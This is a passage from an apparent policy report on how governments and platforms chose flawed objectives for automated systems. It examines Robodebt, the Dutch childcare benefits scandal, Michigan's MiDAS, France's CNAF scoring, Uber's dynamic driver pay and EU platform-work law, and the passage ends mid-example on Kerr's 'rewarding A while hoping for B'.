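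Income averaging does no harm to someone with a steady wage, but many recipients didn't have one. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, in The Conversation, points out that students were especially unlikely to, because their academic year doesn't match the tax year. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, had raised the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that his reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that".

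### The promised savings and the legal advice

The idea came from DHS officials, who by October 2014 had counted 866,857 mismatches over three tax years that nobody had followed up. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all. In November Mark Withnell, the DHS manager for payment integrity, wrote that the savings over four years would "likely approach $1b". The Cabinet proposal put them at $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. The proposal was the largest part of a budget package intended to save $1.7 billion over five years.

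Those savings depended on averaging, because no one had the staff to check that many files properly. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that other departments, especially the Department of Finance, must have understood this. DHS's own analysis had found that averaging increased debts by 13.06%, a modest figure that would have hidden much larger errors for people with irregular work.

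Officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, saw the legal problem early. On 7 November 2014 David Mason advised colleagues that averaging did not accord with the legislation, that the debts could be wrong, and that he couldn't see how anyone would defend them in court. In December an in-house lawyer added, in one cautious sentence, that such debts "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody at DSS passed this advice on to DHS before Christmas.

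By February 2015 a DHS briefing had warned Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February he agreed that the two departments should develop the scheme and the necessary changes. A week later Withnell told two DSS officials that the revised scheme would not use averaging, and deleted the reference to averaging from the proposal. On 25 March Cabinet's budget committee approved a version stating that there would be "no change to how income is assessed" and that no legislation was required.

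Yet the number of reviews was the same, and the projected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The Royal Commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the averaging had been removed. It also noted that an honest proposal would have required a retrospective change to the basis on which people had already received benefits. Parliament and the public would probably have resisted that.

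DHS then ran a pilot in which only about 40% of recipients made contact, so the other 60% would face debts that were based on averaging and probably wrong. According to passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved, and none of them asked whether the scheme should go ahead. DHS left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online, because calls cost money. In September 2016 it began sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had reviewed.

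### A bad target, a wrong sum and an unlawful rule

Under the accuracy test, part of the harm came from malfunctions that better engineering would have fixed. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

Flawless software would still have sent the casual worker the $6,435 demand, because people had instructed it to average her wages and bill her for the difference. If the objective had been to find real overpayments, a system that met it perfectly would have left her alone. The managers' target did not protect her either, because a false debt of $5,850 counted towards savings just as a real one did.

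The scheme's illegality is separate from its badly chosen objective. Parliament could have made averaging lawful, but the casual worker would then have been worse off, because she would really have owed the debt. An agency can also break the law while pursuing a sensible objective. Robodebt combined a savings target that did not depend on accuracy, a bad method of calculation, and a rule that the statute did not allow. Most of the official findings concern the unlawful rule.

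Savings were also a mistaken proxy on the government's own terms. DHS overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, and never achieved the projected savings. From early 2017, carelessness no longer adequately describes the conduct of ministers and officials. They defended the scheme for nearly three more years, even though the press had widely reported demonstrably false debts and a young man's suicide.

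### Who paid

Individual recipients kept winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. Its members set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS recalculated the debts in those cases but otherwise carried on as before, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but DSS did not have the advice finalised.

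Two Federal Court cases in 2019 ended the practice. Madeleine Masterton brought the first, and DHS recalculated her debt to zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. Deanna Amato brought the second, which the government settled, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. By then the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, had reached much the same conclusion.

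A class action followed, with a central claim of unjust enrichment, under which the government must return money it had no legal right to take. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone had been careless or dishonest, or find out who had designed the scheme. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on this claim. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion, slightly more than the whole budget package was supposed to save.

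The parties settled in November 2020 for what The New Daily (2023) puts at $1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and $112 million was compensation. Claimants later reopened the case with evidence from the Royal Commission and alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were exceeding their powers or were reckless about it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

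Restitution was fast and broad because it did not depend on motive, but for the same reason claimants did not learn from it who had chosen the savings target. It also returned only what people had paid and did not compensate them for years of worry. The larger compensation came after a public inquiry had shown what officials knew, and taxpayers bore the cost of all of it.

### Who took the blame

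The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She criticised public servants for the lengths to which they went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also criticised the ministers, finding that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled and that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services in 2017, knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. She wrote that another minister, Christian Porter, "could not rationally have been satisfied" that the scheme was legal. Shorten, a minister in the next government, read that passage out to reporters.

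Two of the recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) come close to addressing the savings target. They would require departments to document the assumptions behind projected savings from compliance measures and give that documentation to the Department of Finance for testing. Others call for agencies to publish the rules behind automated decisions and for a body to audit them.

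Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The agency at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest over one of the six, and a deputy commissioner took the case on. In March 2026 she found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Withnell, for intentionally misleading the DSS officials about averaging in 2015.
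- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, for intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of a first reply, and later claimed falsely that DHS had changed the scheme to meet the objections.

Neither will face prosecution as a result. Their most damaging admissions came in the corruption investigation, and the law bars prosecutors from using those in a criminal trial. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not think the remaining evidence could prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Compelling people to testify made it harder to punish anyone for what had happened, although it produced a much better account of events.

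The investigation cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Morrison, DHS secretary Kathryn Campbell, DHS chief counsel Annette Musolino and DSS official Catherine Halbert.

Both adverse findings concern deception. The deputy commissioner did not ask whether it was wrong to promise $1.1 billion from unexplained mismatches, because her inquiry covered only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. If Withnell had described the averaging openly and pressed for the same target, there would have been no basis for the finding against him. She does mention the target among the causes of his conduct. She also criticises Malisa Golightly, a senior DHS official who was not one of the six, for putting unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme within unrealistic time limits and early cost predictions.

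The deception in 2015 did not produce Robodebt by itself. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the two officials whom Withnell misled knew by the day of the Cabinet decision that the scheme involved averaging. They had accepted the DHS view that this was no different in principle from the old practice of averaging when an officer had looked for better evidence and found none. Some DHS staff honestly believed this from the start. If the Commission is right, several people knew about the averaging, which was the scheme's central flaw, and persuaded themselves that it was lawful. Wilson's conduct probably did more damage, because the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against critics.

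The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. Holmes thought he should have asked why the need for legislation had disappeared between February and March. The deputy commissioner answered that the proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, that he was not a lawyer, and that ministers relied on the departments' final advice as a kind of warranty. She reasoned that if he had asked, officials would have reassured him. This is a good answer to a charge of dishonesty but a weaker one to a charge of carelessness, because a minister who suspects he would get a bad answer has more reason to ask, and he cannot know what the answer would be without asking.

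Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result and stressed that officials had conceived the scheme, that he had relied on their advice and that it began operating after he left the portfolio. These points may reduce his blame, but he still had to answer for the scheme. The deputy commissioner explained that, under Australia's constitutional conventions, a minister is responsible to Cabinet for a department's failures whether or not he is personally at fault.

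It is still hard to name one person or body that set the metric, which is an example of the problem of many hands. Analysts counted the mismatches, managers turned the count into a savings figure, two departments signed off on it, and Cabinet approved it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits. Families lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

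*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, gives the most direct evidence of a financial target. From 2014 the tax office received €25 million a year to check benefit claims more intensively. The benefits director, Gerard Blankestijn, testified that the ministries that had contributed "wanted to actually see" their money returned through savings from the claims stopped by these checks. Staff called the arrangement the "fraud business case". In December 2018 his successor had to put off 1,950 parents' objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them were busy completing the business case.

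This evidence does not quite show that the fraud team had to recover its own costs, although people often say so. The business case covered the monitoring of benefits in general, while a separate team, CAF, investigated childcare agencies suspected of organising fraud. Blankestijn also testified that much of the money came from routine refusals, such as claims by people who did not live in the Netherlands. An advisory committee nevertheless called the business case an entirely inappropriate incentive, and the former state secretary Frans Weekers agreed that it would be perverse if staff had treated it as a target.

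CAF assumed that 80% of a suspect agency's clients were "bad" and 20% "good". Hans Blokpoel, who ran the team, admitted that no evidence supported the figures and said he had meant them as a warning that innocent people would suffer. In the CAF 11 case, officials decided to stop the benefits of about 302 parents more than a month before anyone inspected the agency's records. By CAF's own assumption, about 60 of those parents were innocent. Investigators then found no evidence of fraud at the agency.

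The repayment rule made the damage worse, because officials read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove part of the costs lost the whole allowance. *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a guide to compensation from the benefits office, Toeslagen, gives the example of a parent who had to repay a full year's benefit because one month's receipt was missing. The highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019.

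A perfect fraud detector would have spared the innocent parents in CAF 11, so by the accuracy test their treatment was an error of judgment about who was guilty. But officials who applied the all-or-nothing rule perfectly would still have ruined the parent with the missing receipt. Software was only part of the cause in either case. The tax office used risk-selection models, and the Dutch data protection authority found that including dual nationality in them was unlawful and discriminatory. But people ordered the group-wide stops, and courts approved the repayment rule.

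The inquiry concluded that none of the country's leading politicians and officials had taken responsibility for the affair. Dutch News' *Wide-ranging inquiry into discredited anti-fraud strategy begins* (2023) recalls that the cabinet resigned over it a month later, in January 2021. The state has since had trouble telling victims from other parents. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper investigation's finding that at least 20,000 people who were not really victims had received compensation, typically €30,000. Such mistakes are to be expected when a government pays quickly and checks little, though here the treasury bears the cost rather than a family.

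### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a mistake much like Robodebt's. Between 2013 and 2015, a system called MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, in some cases by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If a claimant didn't answer satisfactorily, the software could make a finding of fraud without anyone reading the file, and the penalty could be four times the disputed benefit. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated findings, it reversed 93% of them.

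If the objective of MiDAS was to detect fraud, that error rate shows it failed, and a perfect version would have harmed few honest people. But as with Robodebt, the instruction in the software was cruder than the stated purpose. It treated a failure to reply as guilt, so even a computer that followed it without error would have penalised someone who never saw the questionnaire.

Claimants sued both the agency and its suppliers. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. A federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, named agency officials and the private contractors behind the system. In 2019 an appeals court let the due-process claim against the officials proceed, without deciding whether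 they were at fault. As in Australia, the successful argument was that the agency had exceeded its powers, in this case by punishing people without giving them a fair chance to reply.

### France's suspicion score

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a statistical model that scores households by the risk that their files contain overpayments, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. Every month the model processes data on more than 32 million people and produces more than 13 million scores, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Having a low income, being unemployed, or receiving disability benefits or the minimum income benefit raises a household's score. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, is one of 25 organisations asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the model.

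Overpayments can happen without fraud. A household whose income changes every month has many more chances to make an honest mistake than one with a steady salary, and its benefits are more likely to depend on the income it reports. Even a model that predicted overpayments perfectly would therefore send inspectors mostly to poorer households. It would spare families that had declared everything correctly, but poor households as a group would still face extra scrutiny because of the decision to look for overpayments. CNAF could use much the same data to look for families who receive less than they are due.

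In their complaint, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, the organisations argue that the scoring lacks a legal basis, is unnecessary and disproportionate, and discriminates. Their claim does not depend on an error rate or on anyone's bad intentions. These grounds could allow the court to review the choice of what to predict, which none of the Robodebt cases did. CNAF replaced the model in January 2026, but La Quadrature du Net has given the court CNAF's own study, which covers both the old and the new versions. The plaintiffs want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union for a ruling that would apply across the EU. In January 2026, with the written stage about to close, La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing that spring.

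## Who is responsible for what a pay algorithm does to gig workers?

Uber built and uses the software that sets its drivers' pay, and it chose the software's objective, so it cannot point to a separate developer or deployer, as the companies in the Impact Pro case could. But Uber does not publish the objective, and outsiders, who have to infer it from what drivers earn, have not established what it is. Public inquiries did eventually establish what officials in Australia and the Netherlands had wanted from their systems.

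### From a commission to two separate prices

When Uber started in the UK, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, at first 20% and later 25%. Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in early 2023 and extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. Software now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on the route, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

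Under the 25% commission, the driver got £15 from a £20 fare, and £22.50 if Uber raised the fare to £30. Now Uber can charge the passenger £30 and still offer the driver £15. The driver sees the £15 before accepting, but not the £30, and Uber bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. Since around the end of 2024, the app has shown drivers Uber's average share for the week, but not its share of any one trip. Uber made a similar change, called "upfront pricing", in the United States in 2022, according to San Francisco Public Press.

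### What the drivers' own data showed

Data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used that right to audit Uber from outside. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, which requested the data on drivers' behalf. They obtained records from 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber's files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by timestamp.

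They calculated hourly pay in two ways. If working time includes every minute a driver is logged in and available, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, allowing for inflation. If it includes only the drive to the passenger and the trip, which is how Uber counts it, pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Drivers had to pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these sums.

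The first measure fell by 14% and the second by only 3%, which suggests that waiting did most of the damage. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rough estimate of how much of a driver's logged-in time Uber counted as work:

before: 22.20 / 37.01 = 60%

after: 19.06 / 35.91 = 53%.

Binns and colleagues also measured an increase in waiting time. In most months since 2023, drivers spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

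Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in experience or hours worked.

Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, which supports its claim that its share has been stable, but the median rose to 29%. Uber sometimes paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulled the mean down, and it sometimes took more than half the fare. Its percentage also tended to be higher on more expensive trips, and drivers earned less per minute on those.

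The average percentage Uber keeps per trip can stay stable while its share of the total money passengers pay grows. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber has kept £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34%. In the audit, the amount Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, when the pandemic disrupted demand, so some of the rise may have other causes.

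The researchers tested how predictable pay was by training statistical models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its length and the time of day. They scored the models with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 on trips in 2022. One trained on 2022 data scored −54 on trips in 2023, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well no longer applied. But a model trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 on trips in 2024. Pay followed a new pattern that someone with enough data could learn, although a driver without a database of other people's trips would need much longer.

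That last result counts against some of the stronger claims about the audit. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's report for the British union federation TUC, cites the audit as showing that predictability "collapsed" and that dynamic pay makes a stable income impossible. "Collapsed" is fair for the changeover, but the audit does not establish that a stable income is impossible under dynamic pay.

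The audit has other limits. It covers 258 of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and people who volunteer their data to a campaign group may have had more trouble with Uber than most. It also compares two periods, with no group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Uber was recruiting at the time, and more drivers would have meant longer waits even under a fixed commission. Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. They can more confidently attribute the variation in Uber's share to dynamic pricing, because a fixed commission does not vary.

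Uber responded to earlier press reports that it took very high shares of fares by saying that these did not hold "when averaged out over the week". The audit's findings largely support Uber's claim about the average, but a driver who has just received half of a £64 fare still has a complaint about that trip.

### Who pays for waiting?

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that Uber drivers are at work whenever they are logged in and available. Uber changed some of its practices afterwards but still pays only for the drive to the passenger and the trip. Because waiting time is unpaid, drivers bear the cost when there are too many of them.

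Suppose passengers in one district need 60 hours of driving during one hour of the evening, and Uber pays drivers £30 for each hour of driving, or £1,800 in all. With 100 drivers logged in, the average driver makes £18 that hour. If Uber recruits another 20, the average falls to £15, but Uber still pays £1,800, and passengers probably get a car sooner. Uber's definition of working time excludes waiting, so by that measure pay is still £30 an hour. As one driver told the researchers, "They have no cost, but we have cost." If Uber also had to pay £12 for each hour of waiting, the 20 extra drivers would cost it £240, and it would have a reason to stop recruiting.

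Part of the harm may come from how many drivers a company recruits and what it counts as work, both of which are simpler than any pricing model. Uber could switch to a published rate per mile, and drivers would still lose money if twice as many of them were waiting for the same passengers.

New York City tried to move this cost onto the companies. Since February 2019, its Taxi and Limousine Commission has set a minimum payment for each trip with the large ride-hailing companies. The formula uses drivers' *utilisation rate*, which is the share of their logged-in time that they spend carrying passengers. In its first version, it was

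minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilisation rate,

with the rate set at 58%. A trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes therefore paid at least $13.34 / 0.58 = $23.00. At a rate of 53%, the same trip would have to pay $25.17. The more time drivers spent idle, the more the companies would owe for each trip.

A company can improve its utilisation rate by finding more passengers or recruiting fewer drivers. It can also stop idle drivers from logging in. Suppose drivers are logged in for 1,000 hours and carry passengers for 530 of them, a rate of 53%. If the company blocks 86 of the idle hours, the rate becomes

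530 / 914 = 58%,

although nobody has carried an extra passenger. The blocked drivers may still be sitting in their cars, waiting for the app to let them in, but the formula no longer counts that time.

Lyft began restricting drivers' access to its app in New York within months of the pay rule, and Uber followed later in 2019. Both companies locked drivers out again in 2024. They blamed the rule. In June 2025 the commission approved a 5% rise in minimum pay and new limits on lockouts, including a requirement to warn drivers in advance.

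The commission chose a mistaken proxy as its metric. The city wanted drivers to earn a decent living from the hours they gave up, but the formula measured only the hours the companies let them log. However, the rule did not require lockouts. The companies chose them over slower recruitment, which would also have raised the rate and spared the drivers already working. The city had less excuse in 2024 than in 2019, because it had known for five years how the companies might respond.

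### What is Uber's software trying to do?

Uber says that dynamic pricing lets it pay more for trips that drivers would otherwise refuse. This is consistent with the trips on which drivers received more than the whole fare. Many drivers suspect that the software looks for the lowest pay somebody will accept. Both explanations could be partly right, since a company maximising its monthly profit would also subsidise some trips to keep its passengers.

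The audit's finding about expensive trips points more towards profit-seeking. If Uber mainly wanted drivers to accept unpopular jobs, it is not obvious why it would pay them less per minute on the most expensive trips. Uber could answer that it uses those trips to subsidise the others, but then the amount it kept per driver-hour would not need to rise by 38%. This is reasonable evidence that the software favours Uber's margin, but it does not show that anybody set it to maximise that margin.

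Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, worried drivers when he told investors in February 2024 that Uber could get better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on their preferences and patterns of behaviour. Uber has since denied that it adjusts the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, or that it uses a history of accepting or refusing trips to personalise pay, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The two statements are compatible if Uber uses behaviour to decide who gets which trip but not what the trip pays, though a driver who received only the bad trips would still lose out. Khosrowshahi also spoke of offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", which is harder to reconcile with the denial.

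Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls the suspected practice *algorithmic wage discrimination*. It means paying people different hourly rates for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas that draw on detailed data about workers' behaviour and local conditions. It need not involve race, sex or any other legally protected characteristic. Dubal objects that people can no longer count on earning more by working longer or better, which makes the job resemble gambling.

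Some of the evidence comes from drivers who put their phones side by side and found that the app offered them different pay for the same ride. San Francisco Public Press also reported on a survey of 2,552 American drivers by two campaign groups. Among those who had turned down low fares, 73% said the app then offered them fewer rides or kept offering low fares. Uber objected that the sample, which the groups recruited through Facebook advertisements, was unrepresentative. The phone experiments are better evidence that offers differ, but they do not show why. Uber might be testing prices at random, for instance, or responding to something about the trip that changed between the two offers.

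If the drivers' suspicion is correct, the accuracy test shows that better prediction makes the harm worse, as it did with the call router that cut off difficult callers. Suppose a passenger pays £20, and the least that three drivers would accept for the trip is £9, £11 and £14. Under the old commission, any of them would have received £15. A system that predicted perfectly would offer each driver only their minimum. The driver who would take £9, perhaps because the rent is due, would lose £6, while the one who can afford to be choosy would lose £1. A less accurate system that guessed £11 for the first driver would leave that driver £2 better off.

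This is the main example here of a possible self-serving objective, because Uber keeps whatever the software saves on pay. But the case against Uber rests more on the conditions in which drivers accept trips than on its wish to spend less. In Uber's defence, employers have always tried to pay no more than they need to, and its drivers can refuse a trip. However, an ordinary job applicant can usually find out the going rate and take a day to think about it, while an Uber driver doesn't know the fare or what the app offered anyone else. One London driver told the TUC that he gets about six seconds to decide.

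Uber should have to account for the results whichever objective it chose, since it controls the software and only Uber knows the software's objective. A driver called Khurram told the TUC that when he complained, Uber blamed "the system". His answer was "you're still controlling that system". Philosophers call this kind of excuse agency laundering, which means using a technology to obscure one's own responsibility. It is harder to say how much blame Uber deserves without knowing the objective. If it wanted shorter waits for passengers and failed to notice what happened to drivers' pay, it was careless, at least until the complaints and the audit arrived. If it told the software to find the lowest pay each driver would accept, it intended drivers to lose money.

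### A fine for the missing human

Uber's largest penalty over its treatment of drivers was for a different system, which automatically deactivated their accounts between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch data protection authority imposed the €824,990,000 fine in August 2026. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), and moved to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters is there.

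Uber's software suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare, and drivers with low customer ratings. According to the regulator, it also removed some of the low-rated drivers permanently. Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate. Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

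The regulator found two breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Uber had let software make decisions with serious consequences without any human involvement, which Article 22 restricts, and it had not told drivers enough about how this worked. Neither finding concerns the system's objective. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the law does not forbid scoring drivers or deactivating them. The regulator also said Uber had since stopped the practice.

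Human review would help some drivers more than others. If the software wrongly suspects a driver of fraud, a reviewer has a good chance of correcting the mistake, because they can look at the route and see that a road was closed. A perfect fraud detector would not have flagged that driver either. But suppose Uber removes everyone whose average rating falls below 4.6, and passengers have marked a driver down to 4.5 because of traffic. A reviewer who only checks that the rule was applied correctly would still remove the driver. A reviewer with the authority to overrule the system might save this driver, but Uber would still be judging driving by ratings that depend on passengers' moods.

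In 2020, a court in Bologna came closer to judging a metric. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), it ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised couriers by cutting their access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Accurate attendance records would not have protected those couriers, because Deliveroo counted such absences as unreliability.

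### The lawsuit over pay

In September 2026 a foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange brought a collective action over pay in Amsterdam's district court. It covers about 241,000 people who have driven for Uber since December 2020 in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland and Romania. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, sets out the foundation's claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set pay and allocate trips, and that it had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data. The foundation wants the court to stop both practices, order Uber to destroy the data, and award compensation. Uber told reporters it had not yet seen the claim but "categorically" rejected the allegations.

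The foundation commissioned Oxera, an economics consultancy, to make preliminary estimates of drivers' losses. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% did, with an average loss of £5,337. These are a claimant's figures, and the court has not tested them. They also imply that about half of the Dutch drivers in the data did not see their hourly earnings fall, which is consistent with Uber's argument that dynamic pricing raises pay for some trips. Other drivers' gains do not compensate those who lost, but the court may have to work out which drivers lost pay before it can award damages for it.

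The foundation also asks for what Uber gained at drivers' expense, or for its profits from the practice. A claim of unjust enrichment let Australians recover their Robodebt payments without proving what any official had intended. Such a claim may be harder to use here because the Australian government had taken identifiable sums from identifiable people, whereas Uber would dispute how much of its profit came from the drivers' data.

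If the claim succeeds, complying will be harder for Uber than it was with deactivations. Uber can pay employees to review a few hundred suspensions, but nobody can review the price of every trip before a driver accepts it. Uber might have to return to a simpler formula. But the foundation's argument is mostly about automation and data, so it probably wouldn't apply to a published rate per mile, even one that paid drivers less.

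Drivers have already won some access to explanations. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed automatically. It held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information needed to explain an algorithmic decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not comply in time, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

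### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives such rights to people who work through apps, including many who are legally self-employed. It explicitly covers software that sets the price of individual jobs. Member states have to ensure that:

- platforms tell workers which decisions their systems make or support, the main factors and their relative importance, and how workers' own behaviour affects the result;
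- workers can get an explanation of any such decision, and written reasons if a platform suspends them or refuses to pay;
- a human being makes any decision to suspend or close an account;
- platforms evaluate the effects of their systems on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and change or withdraw a system if necessary to prevent further breaches of workers' rights;
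- platforms do not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether they will join a union or take collective action.

The disclosure rules require platforms to state the aim of systems that monitor workers, but the corresponding list for systems that make decisions, including about pay, does not mention an aim. A company could disclose that distance, demand and a driver's past refusals carry the most weight without saying whether it chose those weights to shorten passengers' waits or to increase its margin. Knowing the weights would help a driver guess the company's objective, but not confirm it.

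Two other provisions come closer to regulating what the systems do to people. One forbids platforms from using the systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed workers or endanger their health. The other presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, so in countries that count waiting as working time, a platform would have to pay drivers while they wait. That could change its behaviour more than having to explain its algorithm would.

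All of this depends on national law, and most governments are late. Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had transposed the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, where judges can fine them. The directive does not apply in the UK, where the drivers in the Oxford audit work.

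## How do organisations choose bad metrics and lose track of who chose them?

Hospitals trying to find the sick ranked patients by cost, and New York's taxi regulator counted drivers' logged-in hours when it wanted them to earn a decent living. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called this kind of mistake the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. Mullainathan and Obermeyer adapted the title of his paper for their own on health-care proxies.

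### Rewarding what is easy to count

Kerr's (1995) updated version of *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* describes an American insurer that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the insurer paid them too little, but often kept quiet when it paid too much. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

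Kerr suggests four causes. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they overvalue visible work, which is why universities reward publications more than teaching. Sometimes they put fairness or morality ahead of efficiency. And some are hypocrites who want the behaviour they reward but claim not to. Hypocrisy leads to what this report calls a self-serving objective, while the other causes are more likely to produce a mistaken proxy.

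One of Kerr's examples could be either. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 cases the county completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Paying more for one finding was indefensible, but the figures don't prove that it changed the verdicts, because Kerr doesn't compare Broward with a county that paid a flat rate. Most of the people whose cases reached a hearing may have been clearly incapacitated.

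Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so a reward that looks foolish may be part of a sensible compromise. A call centre, for instance, needs both short queues and thorough answers, but it can measure the length of a call much more easily than the quality of an answer.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled pay in that situation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees only imperfect signals of that effort and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each signal. In the simplest version, the employee's tiredness depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided among the tasks.

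Suppose a claims handler has ten hours to split between closing files, which her employer counts, and checking them, which it doesn't. She closes one file an hour and earns £15 for each. If she spends *m* hours closing files and *u* hours checking them, then

pay = 15m, where m + u = 10.

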